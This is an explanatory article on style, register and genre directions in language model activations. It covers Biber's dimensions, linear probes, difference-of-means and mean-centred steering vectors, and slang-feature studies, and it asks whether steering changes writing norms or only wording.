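# Style, Register and Genre Directions in Language Model Activations, and Whether Steering Them Changes Norms or Only Wording

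## What are style, register and genre, and what is a direction in a model's activations?

Style, register and genre are ways texts can differ apart from their subject matter. A scientific abstract and a text message can report the same discovery in almost entirely different words. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in either manner. Researchers look for the difference in a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes a text. They often describe a property such as formality as a *direction*, meaning that the more formal a text is, the further its activations lie along one line. Adding that direction to the activations while the model generates text can make the output more formal. But formal writing also involves practices such as hedging uncertain claims and naming sources. When a model is pushed toward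 formality, its output might follow those practices or only use more formal vocabulary.

### Register, genre and style in linguistics

Computational researchers often borrow their definitions from Biber and Conrad's linguistics textbook, *Register, Genre, and Style*. A *register* is a variety of language associated with a situation of use. An analyst describes the situation, counts the grammatical features that are common across many texts from it, and uses the situation to explain the counts. People talking face to face can answer one another and often talk about their own lives, so conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and keeps her feelings out of the story, so news has few of these. Both registers use nouns and pronouns, but at different frequencies. *Genre* concerns the conventional structure of a whole text, and a genre feature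 may appear only once, like the greeting that opens a letter. Biber and Conrad use *style* for features that reflect the taste of an author or a period rather than serve a function in the situation.

Other linguists define these terms differently. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, argues that register and genre are two ways of looking at the same thing. Register refers to the language itself, and genre refers to membership of a category that a culture recognises. Wills and affidavits, for instance, are genres that use the legal register. Lee adds that genres carry social expectations beyond their typical grammar. He also suggests that formality is perhaps the most basic scale of style.

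Computing research separates these terms even less clearly. Argamon (2019) complains in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* that much of the literature uses "register", "genre" and "text type" interchangeably. "Style" also has a broad meaning in this literature, how something is said rather than what is said, which covers both register and genre when the difference between them does not matter. When it does matter, registers are ways of writing that go with a situation, such as casual chat or the research article, and genres are conventional kinds of text, such as the news report, the screenplay or the fantasy story.

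### Biber's six dimensions

The idea that style has directions is older than language models. In 1960 John Carroll counted 39 linguistic variables in 150 short passages and reduced them to six "vectors of prose style". He used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of variables that rise and fall together. In *Multi-Dimensional analysis*, a memoir of his research, Biber (2014) describes Carroll's paper as a large influence.

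Biber's best-known study, a book of 1988, applied the method to a collection that spanned 23 registers of spoken and written English. A computer program tagged the grammar of each text and counted 67 features, such as past-tense verbs, contractions, passives and nouns. Factor analysis then picked out sets of features that tend to occur in the same texts. The last step was interpretation, and the chapter that carries it out, *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (1988), rests on an explicit assumption: features occur together because they serve a shared communicative function. A text's position on a dimension is a weighted sum of its counts,

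D = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆₇z₆₇,

where zᵢ is the frequency of feature i relative to its average in the collection, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature on the dimension. Features with negligible weights drop out.

The labels in the table follow *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025). The features come from the list of weights in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026), which reprints them from the book.

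| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved: "I" and "you", contractions, verbs of thought such as "think" | Informational: nouns, long words, prepositions |
| 2 | Narrative: past tense, "he" and "she" | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Explicit reference: relative clauses, nouns made from verbs ("refusal") | Situation-dependent reference: adverbs of time and place |
| 4 | Overt persuasion: infinitives, "will", "must", conditional clauses | Neutral exposition |
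| 5 | Abstract information: passives, connectives such as "however" | Non-abstract information |
| 6 | Elaboration in real time: "that" clauses, demonstratives | Integrated information |

The first dimension has the best support. Biber reports that a contrast between "oral" and "literate" language was the first dimension in nearly all later studies of this kind, including studies of Somali and Korean, and that a narrative dimension recurred almost as reliably. *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar analysis on web texts with 96 features. The involved–informational contrast reappeared as the second component, and some of Biber's other dimensions merged. Lee had already questioned whether the full set was statistically valid and stable. The oral–literate contrast therefore looks like a real property of language, but the count of six dimensions may be more a result of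 using one collection of texts and one list of features.

Counting hedging words can mislead, because more "may" in a text is weak evidence that the text has moved toward the habits of a research article. Biber's weights place both "general hedges" (such as "maybe" and "sort of") and possibility modals (such as "may" and "might") at the *involved* end of his first dimension, with conversation and away from research prose. "Seem" and "appear" fall on a seventh factor, outside his six dimensions.

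Argamon describes each text as a point in a space whose axes are linguistic features. The aim is to find the main directions in which the points spread out. Work on language models uses the same geometry, but the axes are the model's activations instead of linguistic features.

### One claim in four kinds of text

Kinds of text differ in more than grammar, which a finding about cats can illustrate. In *The role of cat eye narrowing movements in cat–human communication* (Humphrey, Proops and colleagues, 2020), a stranger sat or crouched opposite a cat for a minute, either blinking slowly at it or keeping a neutral face, and then offered a hand. On a scale from 1 (avoid) to 3 (approach), the 18 cats in the analysis averaged 2.78 after slow blinking and 2.39 after the neutral face (p = 0.035). Here are four invented versions of the finding.

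- **Abstract:** "Cats (n = 18) approached an unfamiliar person more readily after slow blinking than after a neutral face. This suggests that the behaviour may act as a friendly signal."
- **Encyclopedia entry:** "Slow blinking is a facial behaviour of domestic cats. In a 2020 experiment, cats approached a stranger more readily after the stranger had blinked slowly at them." A footnote gives the reference.
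- **Chat message:** "omg blink rly slowly at a cat and it'll come right over"
- **Fiction:** "Ines shut her eyes, slowly, and when she opened them the cat had crossed the yard to her hand."

These texts differ in vocabulary and in what readers may hold the writer to. A *norm* is a practice that readers expect in a kind of text, and the norms that matter here are hedging, citing sources, and care about facts. The published abstract contains "suggests" and "may" because a study of eighteen cats cannot settle the question, and a referee would object if the doubt were left out. An encyclopedia's readers want a source they can check. Friends in a chat expect neither hedging nor sources, though they would mind a plain falsehood. Ines's cat need not behave like any real cat, and a reader who complained about that would have misunderstood what a story is.

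These norms do not always occur together, even in human writing. The published abstract hedges and cites nothing, while the introduction to the same article cites other work in nearly every sentence. The encyclopedia entry also cites sources but rarely hedges. *Slow Blink Eye Closure in Shelter Cats Is Related to Quicker Adoption* (Humphrey, Stringer and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same laboratory, opens with a summary for lay readers. It hedges the interpretation (slow blinking "appears to be" positive communication) but states without hedging that cats are more likely to approach afterwards. A model could likewise learn one norm of a genre and miss another.

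### Activations, probes and directions

A language model first cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers, and at each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + (what layer l computes from the stream).

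The last vector in the stack determines the probabilities of the next token. In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, each vector has 1,600 numbers, so a text's activations at a given layer are points in a space with 1,600 axes. None of the axes is labeled with a meaning such as "nouns" or "past tense".

A *linear probe* is one way to find a property in that space. The researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, say formal and informal, and fits a linear classifier that estimates the probability of "formal" as σ(w · h + b). Here w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the classifier does well on texts outside its training set, the activations contain linearly readable information about formality, but the model may not use that information when it writes.

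*Difference of means* is simpler still. The researcher averages the activations of the formal texts, averages those of the informal texts, and subtracts:

v = mean(formal) − mean(informal).

Suppose that activations have two dimensions, and that formal texts average (2, 1) and informal texts average (0, 1). The difference between these averages is v = (2, 0). If a new text has activation h = (0.5, 3), its projection onto v has the coefficient (h · v)/(v · v) = 1/4, which gives the point (0.5, 0). Informal texts average 0 along this direction and formal texts average 2, so the new text, at 0.5, is classed as fairly informal. Its second coordinate, 3, does not affect this result.

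*Activation steering* uses the same direction to write instead of read. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h + αv,

where the coefficient α sets the strength of the push. With α = 0.75 the new point moves to (2, 3), level with the average formal text. With α = 5 it lands at (10.5, 3), far from any activation in the example, where there is little reason to expect sensible text. A negative α pushes toward informality.

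The second coordinate did not change because the two groups of texts had the same average on it. Suppose it tracks how carefully a text handles evidence, and that the formal texts in the sample were also more careful, with an average of (2, 2). Then v = (2, 1), and steering with α = 1 moves the new text to (2.5, 4), which makes it both more formal and more careful. A difference of means includes everything on which the two groups differ on average, whatever the researcher calls it. Even the direction (2, 0), which changes only the first coordinate, may affect more than formality in a real model, because later layers use the altered vector in their own computations and may change other features as a result.

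In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered a model using only two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. Adding a wedding vector to GPT-2 XL at the best layer raised the share of outputs containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Steering can also have *side effects*, which are changes in behaviour it doesn't target. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, an open model from Meta, away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

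A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions without labelled texts. It is a second, smaller network that re-expresses each activation as a few active *features* out of many thousands:

f = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Uf + c.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h while penalising the total activity in f. Each column of U is the direction for one feature. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most, and they can steer with its column as they would with v. The labels they give features are interpretations, much as Biber's were.

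Prompting changes a model's style by changing the text it receives, and training does so by changing its weights, the fixed numbers that define the network. Steering changes neither. Turner and colleagues give a reason to expect different results from steering, using the example of a hypothetical model that has learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Because nothing in its training data is both eloquent and mathematical, perhaps no prompt would elicit eloquent mathematical prose, but steering might activate both abilities together. This is a conjecture, but if it holds, steering could also separate a style from the norms that usually go with it.

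### Words, visible signs and practices

Suppose someone steers a model toward the research article genre and then asks it about cats and blinking. The steering might change only the wording. The model might write "exhibit an increased propensity to approach" instead of "come right over" and use more nouns, but still state the claim as confidently as before.

The push could also change the visible signs of a norm. The answer now uses "may" and "suggests", names a study and gives a sample size, so a reader would think it was careful work. But the study might not exist, and the model might be adding "may" to every sentence, even where it is almost never wrong.

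When the *practice* changes as well as the wording, the model hedges only where it is likely to be wrong, so its expressed uncertainty, meaning the doubt its wording conveys to a reader, follows the actual risk of error. The sources it cites exist and support the claims it cites them for, and the sample size it reports is the real one.

Counting words can detect a change in vocabulary or in visible signs. To detect a change in practice, an experimenter has to compare the text with something outside it, such as the right answers, the cited articles, or the model's record on similar questions. Tests of style usually omit this comparison, sometimes deliberately. Milička and colleagues prompted models to continue human texts in the same style and told them that the result "does not need to be factually correct". Nieth and colleagues, who compared seven prompted models with human writers on Biber's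 67 features, warn that the closest match to human language is not guaranteed to be factually correct.

There is some reason to doubt that steering a model toward a register's wording would also make it adopt the register's practices, such as checking claims. Biber and Conrad argue that the situation comes first and the language follows from it. They point out that people don't decide to use pronouns and questions and then look for someone to talk to. Steering comes close to reversing the order in this way, since it supplies the language of a research article without the referees and readers who would check the claims. But a model learns from texts in which the wording and the checking often occurred together, so a direction drawn from those texts may carry traces of both.

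## Can formality, register and genre be read from a model's activations?

A linear probe can separate stories from instructions, or situations that call for polite Japanese from those that don't, with scores above 0.9 on clean test sets. It is harder to show that the probe has found style, because texts that differ in formality or genre usually also differ in topic, length and vocabulary, and a probe can use any of these differences to classify them. The evidence is also uneven, since work on formality relies heavily on word lists, work on genre relies heavily on older models, and the best-controlled study of register examines slang.

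### Formality

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Representation Of Lexical Stylistic Features In Language Models' Embedding Space*, built a formality direction from only seven pairs of words. They compared its accuracy at each layer of each model with two simple baselines, always guessing the more common label and judging by word frequency. They also compared the language models with static embeddings such as GloVe, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence around it. Static vectors captured stylistic features such as formality more accurately for single words and phrases, while the language models did better on whole sentences. Much of formality is therefore a matter of vocabulary, such as the difference between "start" and "commence", and can be detected without a language model. The language models' advantage on sentences suggests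 that their activations add information from context.

Vocabulary also seems important in a newer result on a related kind of style, wording associated with women or with men. *It's How You Ask* (2026) probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for this wording. Accuracy on 2,068 samples peaked at 0.988 in layer 5 of 28. A separate probe for the gender of the name signed at the end reached only 0.717, so the name cannot explain the higher score. The early peak suggests that the probe relies mostly on individual words and phrases, and the paper itself counts these features with a pattern-matching script that needs no language model.

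Labels are a further problem. Much work on formality uses GYAFC, a dataset of informal sentences paired with formal versions. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) reports that a conventional classifier agreed with 91.1% of the labels on roughly 100,000 "formal" sentences, but that only 98 of a sample of 1,000 passed when GPT-4o applied a stricter definition. The exact figure depends on how strict the definition is, but three human annotators also found that the dataset often mixes casual or semi-formal sentences in with formal ones. "Blue is my favorite color", for example, is more formal than many ways of putting it, yet it would look out of place in an official statement. Because the labels are relative, a direction drawn from them would run from very casual to slightly less casual, and there is no reason to expect it to extend to the prose of a research article.

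### Topic, length and tell-tale words

Suppose a researcher uses legal contracts as formal text and messages from a football forum as informal text. A probe could classify 99% of the texts correctly by detecting whether they are about football. It could also rely on length, since contracts are long, or on a few words such as "hereby" and "lol".

One control is to compare the probe with a classifier that is given only the words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes this comparison, though not for style. It uses probes to predict, from a model's activations, which capabilities a user's request would need. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got 94.0% completely right, against 83.3% for a classifier given only which words occurred. The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, and the probe fell to 60.5% and the word-based classifier to 38.6%. So the probe relied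 heavily on surface wording, but it also picked up information that the words alone did not provide. An equivalent test for formality would use abusive messages in legal vocabulary, or careful, courteous ones full of slang.

This means little unless the rival classifier is good. In *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026), researchers sampled 30 responses to the same prompt, which holds the subject roughly constant, and looked for the main directions along which the activations varied. An LLM judge named these directions. For the model Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of them matched something that human annotators had listed as a stylistic choice for that prompt. When the researchers repeated the procedure on vectors from a separate text encoder, only 38.4% matched, and the directions mostly tracked length and shared vocabulary. But that encoder was trained to match texts by meaning, and *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann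 and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark of 96 datasets for comparing measures of style, found that encoders of this type consistently do badly at style. Simple counts of function words or parts of speech would have been a stronger baseline.

Holding the topic fixed by design is the cleanest control. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) uses texts based on the French writer Raymond Queneau, whose *Exercises in Style* retells one trivial incident on a bus 99 times. Matching the topic can introduce a new difference, though. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), researchers trained probes to recognise individual users' styles by comparing each user's real texts with a model's neutral responses to the same inputs. The probes separated the two well at every layer, with an AUC above 0.85. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example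 above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But because people wrote all the positive examples and a model wrote all the negative ones, a probe could do well by telling human writing from model writing, without detecting anything specific to a particular user.

When nobody can match the texts in advance, it is possible to subtract the confound afterwards. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), researchers examined probes that seemed to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. The examples came from three different datasets, so they first asked whether an identical probe could predict the dataset equally well. Then they fitted a regression that predicts each activation h from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length. They subtracted the prediction,

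r = h − ĥ,

and probed what was left. If accuracy on r falls to chance, format could account for the whole of the original result. This control has a weakness of its own. When each category comes from a single source, subtracting the source also subtracts the category, and the probe will fail on r whether or not the model represents the category. A study of genre would need several sources for each genre before the method could tell it anything.

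### Register

Japanese makes register unusually easy to study because its grammar requires speakers to choose a verb form according to who is talking to whom. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, wrote 56 pairs of prompts that differ in social situation but share a topic and general wording. In some pairs, a junior employee addresses a client's senior manager. He probed TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model with 28 layers, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any verb.

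At layer 15, the probe for honorifics reached a balanced accuracy of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for a random direction and 0.5 for guessing. A plain difference of means came within a point or two of the trained probe wherever there was a detectable signal. Braun also measured which verb form the model preferred, and on 93% of items this preference changed when the situation changed.

This is closer to Biber and Conrad's idea of register than anything in the work on formality, because the probe detects what the situation calls for rather than polite words. The test is small, with 56 pairs and 30% of the data held out, so each score rests on about 34 prompts, though Braun averaged over five random splits. A prompt about a client also has to mention the client, so the probe may be responding to words for people of high rank. Braun had not yet steered with the direction, so it is not known whether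 it affects which verb the model produces.

Two of Braun's other probes had misleading scores. His probe for indirect refusals, the Japanese habit of declining without saying no, scored 0.95. But when he corrected for the length of the possible replies, the model's preference followed the situation on only 43% of items, and he concluded that his examples had mixed up politeness with length. His probe for verbs that depend on who belongs to the speaker's group scored 0.38, no better than guessing, yet the model's preferences changed with the situation 79% of the time. Braun's explanation is that the model works out this contrast while writing and does not store it at the end of the prompt. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a distinction.

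Korean, which also marks politeness in its grammar, provides some supporting evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports features for polite verb endings from around layer 9 and for honorifics at layer 10, while features in the earliest layers mostly respond to basic particles and pieces of words. These labels are interpretations of what activates each feature, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for them.

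### Genre

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to predict a text's category from the activations of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. For their first dataset, they had the chat version of the same model write texts from 669 prompts. GPT-4 then split these into chunks and labelled each as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative or code, and people checked the labels. Their second dataset was CORE, a large collection of web pages that linguists had sorted by register. They merged its registers into eight broad categories, such as news report, opinion and personal blog. They averaged the activations over all tokens in each chunk or page before classifying it.

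The best macro F1 score was 0.98 on the synthetic text and 0.71 on CORE. Macro F1 combines the share of a category's texts that the classifier finds with how often its guesses are right, and weights all categories equally. One would expect this drop when moving from synthetic text to web text, where an opinion piece and a personal blog can look much alike.

As a control, the team repeated everything on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights. The real model did better, which they took to mean that the probes rely on "true representations" and not on spurious correlations. The control doesn't establish this, because a trained network also represents topic better than an untrained one, and the probes could be using topic. For example, CORE's categories include both news reports and sports reports, whose most obvious difference is their subject matter.

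Rivera Soto and colleagues report less encouraging results for both genre and register. They took the vector at the last token of a text, without any training to pick out style, and tested how well it grouped and matched texts. Their comparisons mostly use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The last column of the table shows a harder test, which is to order texts by style when an extra text on the same topic is included as a distractor. All scores are out of 100.

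| Representation of the text | Genre | Register | Ordering by style despite a topic distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, last token | 41.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base, last token | 44.4 | 34.6 | 25.7 |
| Counts of function words | 51.0 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| Surface and part-of-speech features | 54.6 | 38.6 | 24.9 |
| StyleDistance, an encoder trained for style | 62.8 | 40.0 | 44.2 |

Counts of words such as "the" and "of" outperform the activations of a much larger network on genre, and slightly on register. This doesn't refute the probing results, because a trained probe can give weight to the few directions that matter, whereas a raw similarity score mixes them with everything else in the vector. The last token may also be less informative than an average over the whole text, which Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used. But Rivera Soto and colleagues trained linear probes for one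 task, recovering grammatical and surface features sorted into five bins, where guessing gives about 20% accuracy. GPT-2 XL reached 48.7%, and weighted word and phrase counts reached 55.7%. The activations carry the information, but in these tests they rarely outperform good word or phrase counts.

The benchmark's register categories are also somewhat doubtful, since they include spam and hate speech alongside formality and politeness. Argamon had complained about such choices years earlier, saying that researchers tend to pick register categories for convenience, often by taking whatever labels came with the corpus. Unclear labels limit what a probe can show about register, because the probe is trained to predict those labels.

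Studies also disagree about which layers represent style most clearly. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues found that deeper layers worked better, as did the work on individual users, while the probe for wording associated with women or men peaked at layer 5 and Braun's peaked in the middle of the network. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) places the strongest contrast for literary style at layer 18. It also reports that 27,122 of the 32,768 neurons in layers 16 to 23 responded differently to the two kinds of text at the usual threshold of statistical significance, when about 1,600 would do so by chance. The average difference was only around a tenth of a standard deviation. This pattern could come from a faint difference spread across most of the network, or from two sets of texts that differ in many ways besides style, but not from a few "style neurons". The studies may disagree about layers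 because a contrast in vocabulary is available in the early layers, while a contrast that depends on the situation or on a whole passage takes more layers to compute. No study has tested this explanation with the same texts and the same model.

### Genre vectors from mean-centring

A difference of means needs two contrasting sets of texts, which suits formality but not fantasy, because fantasy has no opposite. Averaging the activations of fantasy stories doesn't work either, because a language model's activations share a large common offset that obscures whatever is specific to fantasy.

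Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, dealt with this by subtracting the average activation of general text. They write each activation from the target texts as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + nᵢ,

where f is the direction they want, αᵢ is how strongly text i shows it, b is the offset common to all text, and nᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that text. Averaging over many texts cancels the nᵢ and leaves αf + b. The average over general text is roughly b. Subtracting one from the other leaves a multiple of f.

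Suppose the average activation is (10, 10) for general text, (11, 10) for fantasy and (10, 11) for science fiction. The two genre averages have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so they point in almost the same direction. Subtracting the general-text average from each leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 XL. Jorgensen and colleagues checked which vocabulary items each genre vector points toward most strongly at layer 29. Some of these items are word fragments, because the model's vocabulary includes parts of words.

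| | Fantasy | Science fiction | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | the same five | the same five |
| After mean-centring | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

They then tested steering by cutting stories from each genre in half, giving the first half to GPT-2 Small, and adding another genre's vector while the model wrote the next 80 tokens. To measure the effect, they listed word stems that occurred in only one genre's stories. Steering raised the frequency of the target genre's words and lowered that of the original genre's. For Llama-2 7B, a larger model, they give a single example, with a prompt about a boy kicking a football. The unsteered model had the boy announce that he would turn professional, while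 the model steered with the fantasy vector had him find a magical fairy in the garden.

Mean-centring was an advance in method that also helped outside storytelling. On six small tasks, such as naming a country's capital, it raised the accuracy of steering in GPT-J, another early open model, from 29.2% to 45.7%. The storytelling result is more limited as evidence that a model represents genre. "Interstellar" and "victorious" reflect the stories' subject matter. The method removes what fantasy shares with general text and keeps everything else, so subject matter such as fairies ends up in the same vector as the conventions of storytelling. Success was measured by counting genre words, which also cannot show whether a continuation is structured like a fantasy story or only mentions a fairy.

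### Literal and slang uses of the same word

*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) addresses tell-tale words most directly. Every target word in its dataset occurs in two senses. For example, "fire" means a disaster in a sentence about London 300 years ago and is a compliment in "That movie was straight fire". Because the token is the same in both, a feature that distinguishes the two uses has to draw on the context.

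They collected 8,621 labelled uses in such sentences, covering 130 target words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian. All the sentences came from people, but GPT-4o-mini supplied many of the labels. In manual checks, at least 92% of the uses it labelled as slang were slang. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open chat model from Google, using a public sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features per layer. They recorded which features were active on the target word at layers 9 and 20.

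They scored each feature i by how much more often it fires on slang than on literal uses:

Δᵢ = P(fᵢ > 0 | slang) − P(fᵢ > 0 | literal).

One feature at layer 20, for example, fired on 40.7% of slang tokens in English and 1.0% of literal ones, which gives a score of 39.7 points. Its score was 42.0 points in Russian and 13.0 in Hebrew. But across the three languages, even this feature fired on only 24% of slang tokens, so the signal must be spread over many features.

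Kialy and colleagues then took the 100 highest-scoring features in each language and found that 9 were on all three lists at layer 9, and 10 at layer 20. To estimate how much overlap chance would produce, they shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times and repeated the procedure. Some features fire far more often than others, which would create some overlap anyway, and shuffling the labels preserves this. The shuffled overlap averaged 0.74 features and never exceeded 7. The three languages therefore share a core of features, but a small one. Another 30 or so features appeared on exactly two lists, and about 210 on only one.

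The shared features also point in related directions. At layer 20, the average cosine similarity between two of them was 0.152, compared with 0.0195 (ignoring sign) between a shared feature and a random one, a ratio of 7.8. At layer 9 the ratio was 4.3. These ratios make the features look a little more alike than they are, because a cosine of 0.152 still corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees. The ten features form a loose cluster in a space where almost everything else is at right angles, but they are too far apart to call a single "informality direction". When the team checked which vocabulary items the features promote, about half gave lists with an obvious theme, including "dudes", "vibes" and "swag", and the rest gave nothing readable.

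For the steering test, Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten features at layer 20, scaled the result to length 1, and added it at every generated token with one of six coefficients from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal). The model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was", in nine languages, six of which had not been used to find the features. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1, and for four languages a fluent speaker rated 30 completions to check the ratings.

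| Language | Used to find the features? | Correlation between coefficient and formality | Correlation between LLM judge and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| Hebrew | yes | −0.40 | 0.47 |
| Russian | yes | −0.51 | 0.37 |
| German | no | −0.46 | 0.80 |
| Japanese | no | −0.51 | not measured |
| Thai | no | −0.50 | not measured |
| Amharic | no | −0.44 | not measured |
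| Hindi | no | −0.43 | not measured |
| Georgian | no | −0.33 | not measured |

The correlation is negative because formality falls as the coefficient rises. Across the six unseen languages, average formality fell from 0.548 at the formal extreme to 0.245 at the informal one, with most of the change on the informal side. At a correlation of −0.5, the coefficient accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. For Georgian, it accounts for about a tenth. Some of the remaining variation is expected because the sentence openings differ and the judge is noisy.

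Two checks make the effect more convincing. In the first, steering with vectors built from ten random features at a time left average formality in English flat, at 0.43 for a coefficient of −150 and 0.44 for 150. Over the same range, the shared features moved it from 0.62 to 0.17. So pushing hard in an arbitrary direction does not make text casual, and the judge was not simply mistaking damaged text for slang. In the second check, which looked at wording, about 90% of completions stayed in the right language, and most of the rest switched to English. The informal completions used local slang, such as Russian "бомба" ("a blast"), rather than translations of one English phrase. The team acknowledges that the shared features may be partly anchored in English, since even features with no slang signal in English tend to promote English words.

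The informal signal also extends beyond the ten shared features. The team steered English with features that ranked high in both Hebrew and Russian, excluding any that ranked high in English, and got a correlation of −0.72. Features cluster less tightly at layer 9, yet steering there worked better than at layer 20 (around −0.63) in all three source languages, so tight clustering is evidently a poor guide to how well a direction steers.

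Several limitations weaken this evidence about register. The procedure has been tried on only one model. The judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.62 overall, and it was weakest in Hebrew and Russian, two of the three languages that supplied the features. Five of the six unseen languages had no human ratings. Human raters also disagreed with each other somewhat, with correlations of 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew, so differences between languages in the table may be noise, though the general trend probably holds. The Hebrew data are also narrow, with five words supplying 78.5% of the slang.

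The larger issue is that Kialy and colleagues use slang as a proxy for register. Slang is vocabulary that marks membership of a group and goes out of date, while informal register is a manner of writing that includes contractions, loose syntax and direct address. Plenty of informal text contains no slang. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that features found on single words changed the formality of whole completions.

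The slang and literal uses of a word also differ in meaning. "Sick", for example, can mean impressive or ill. Many of the slang uses express strong approval, and the words that the strongest features promote include "awesome" and "coolest". Most of the 20 sentence openings invite an opinion about a film, a meal or a party. Part of what looks like informality could therefore be enthusiasm. The feeling can't always be approval, because the most common Russian slang terms include "треш" ("trash"), but strong feeling of some kind would fit the data well. Comparing slang with warm but formal praise would help to separate informality from enthusiasm.

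Kialy and colleagues doubt that anyone could completely separate register from content. They describe the features as strongly associated with informal register, not as a content-free representation of it, and they argue that speakers create a register partly through the meanings and attitudes they choose. On that view, even perfectly matched sentences would not yield a direction for pure informality, and adding an informality direction to a model would change some of the content along with the wording.

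## What changes in the text when a style direction is added?

Adding a style direction to a model's activations can make its text more formal, more casual or more fearful, and readers notice the difference. This steering works well for some styles and poorly for others, and when the direction is added too strongly, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. Nearly all of the evidence comes from steering experiments, which often use prompting as a comparison.

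### Style vectors from labelled text

*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) extended the two-prompt method of Turner and colleagues to whole collections of text. Konen and colleagues used Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. For each style, they averaged the model's activations over the texts in that style and subtracted the average over the texts in all the other styles.

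They added this vector, multiplied by a strength λ, at layers 18, 19 and 20 while the model wrote its answer. They chose these layers because probes there separated positive from negative restaurant reviews almost perfectly.

An alternative to recording activations is to search for a vector that makes the model produce one particular sentence from an empty prompt, and then average many such vectors. The search took 150 hours for the restaurant reviews and yielded 470 usable vectors. Recording activations took at most eight hours per dataset, covered every text and steered the model more strongly, so later work mostly uses that method.

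The test used 49 questions that left room for opinion or description, such as what German bread rolls taste like, and 50 that had a single correct answer, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. The vectors changed the sentiment and emotion of answers to the open questions and left the factual answers almost unchanged. Konen and colleagues found this reassuring, since a model should stay neutral when asked for a fact. But they scored the answers with automatic classifiers for sentiment and emotion, which could not detect factual errors, because the wrong painter's name is as neutral an answer as "Leonardo da Vinci".

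Some of their examples show content changing along with style. A vector for positive sentiment, drawn from restaurant reviews, turned a question about family life in 1980 into an answer about breakfast, lunch and dinner. When the model was asked about happiness, a vector for Shakespearean English added old-fashioned words such as "wherein", but also a reference to a soul commending itself to the Lord. The answer steered toward modern English mentioned contentment and purpose. This is only one pair of answers, and the team did not score Shakespearean style, but it suggests that the vector carried some of the old texts' beliefs as well as their vocabulary.

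### Formality and dynamic steering

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, studied how strongly to steer at each point in an answer. They steered the chat version of Mistral 7B toward formal or informal text, safe or unsafe answers, and other languages. They computed a separate vector for each successive token, using pairs of prompts that contained sample answers with opposite properties.

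Steering only the first token usually failed. It appeared to work for formality only because Mistral writes formally by default. Steering every token with the same strength changed the style more dependably but made the text less fluent, as measured by *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Modest steering toward French, Italian or Spanish barely raised perplexity, whereas even light steering toward formal or informal text raised it substantially.

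Part of that rise in perplexity may not be damage. Scalena and colleagues took an answer the model had written with sample answers in its prompt, and measured how improbable that answer was under the steered model. Perplexity would also rise if the steered model tended to produce different but equally fluent words, which could easily happen because there are many ways to be formal.

Their remedy, *dynamic activation composition*, recalculates the strength at every token. It compares the model's next-token probabilities without steering, p, with the probabilities under strong steering, q. After discarding unlikely tokens, it sets

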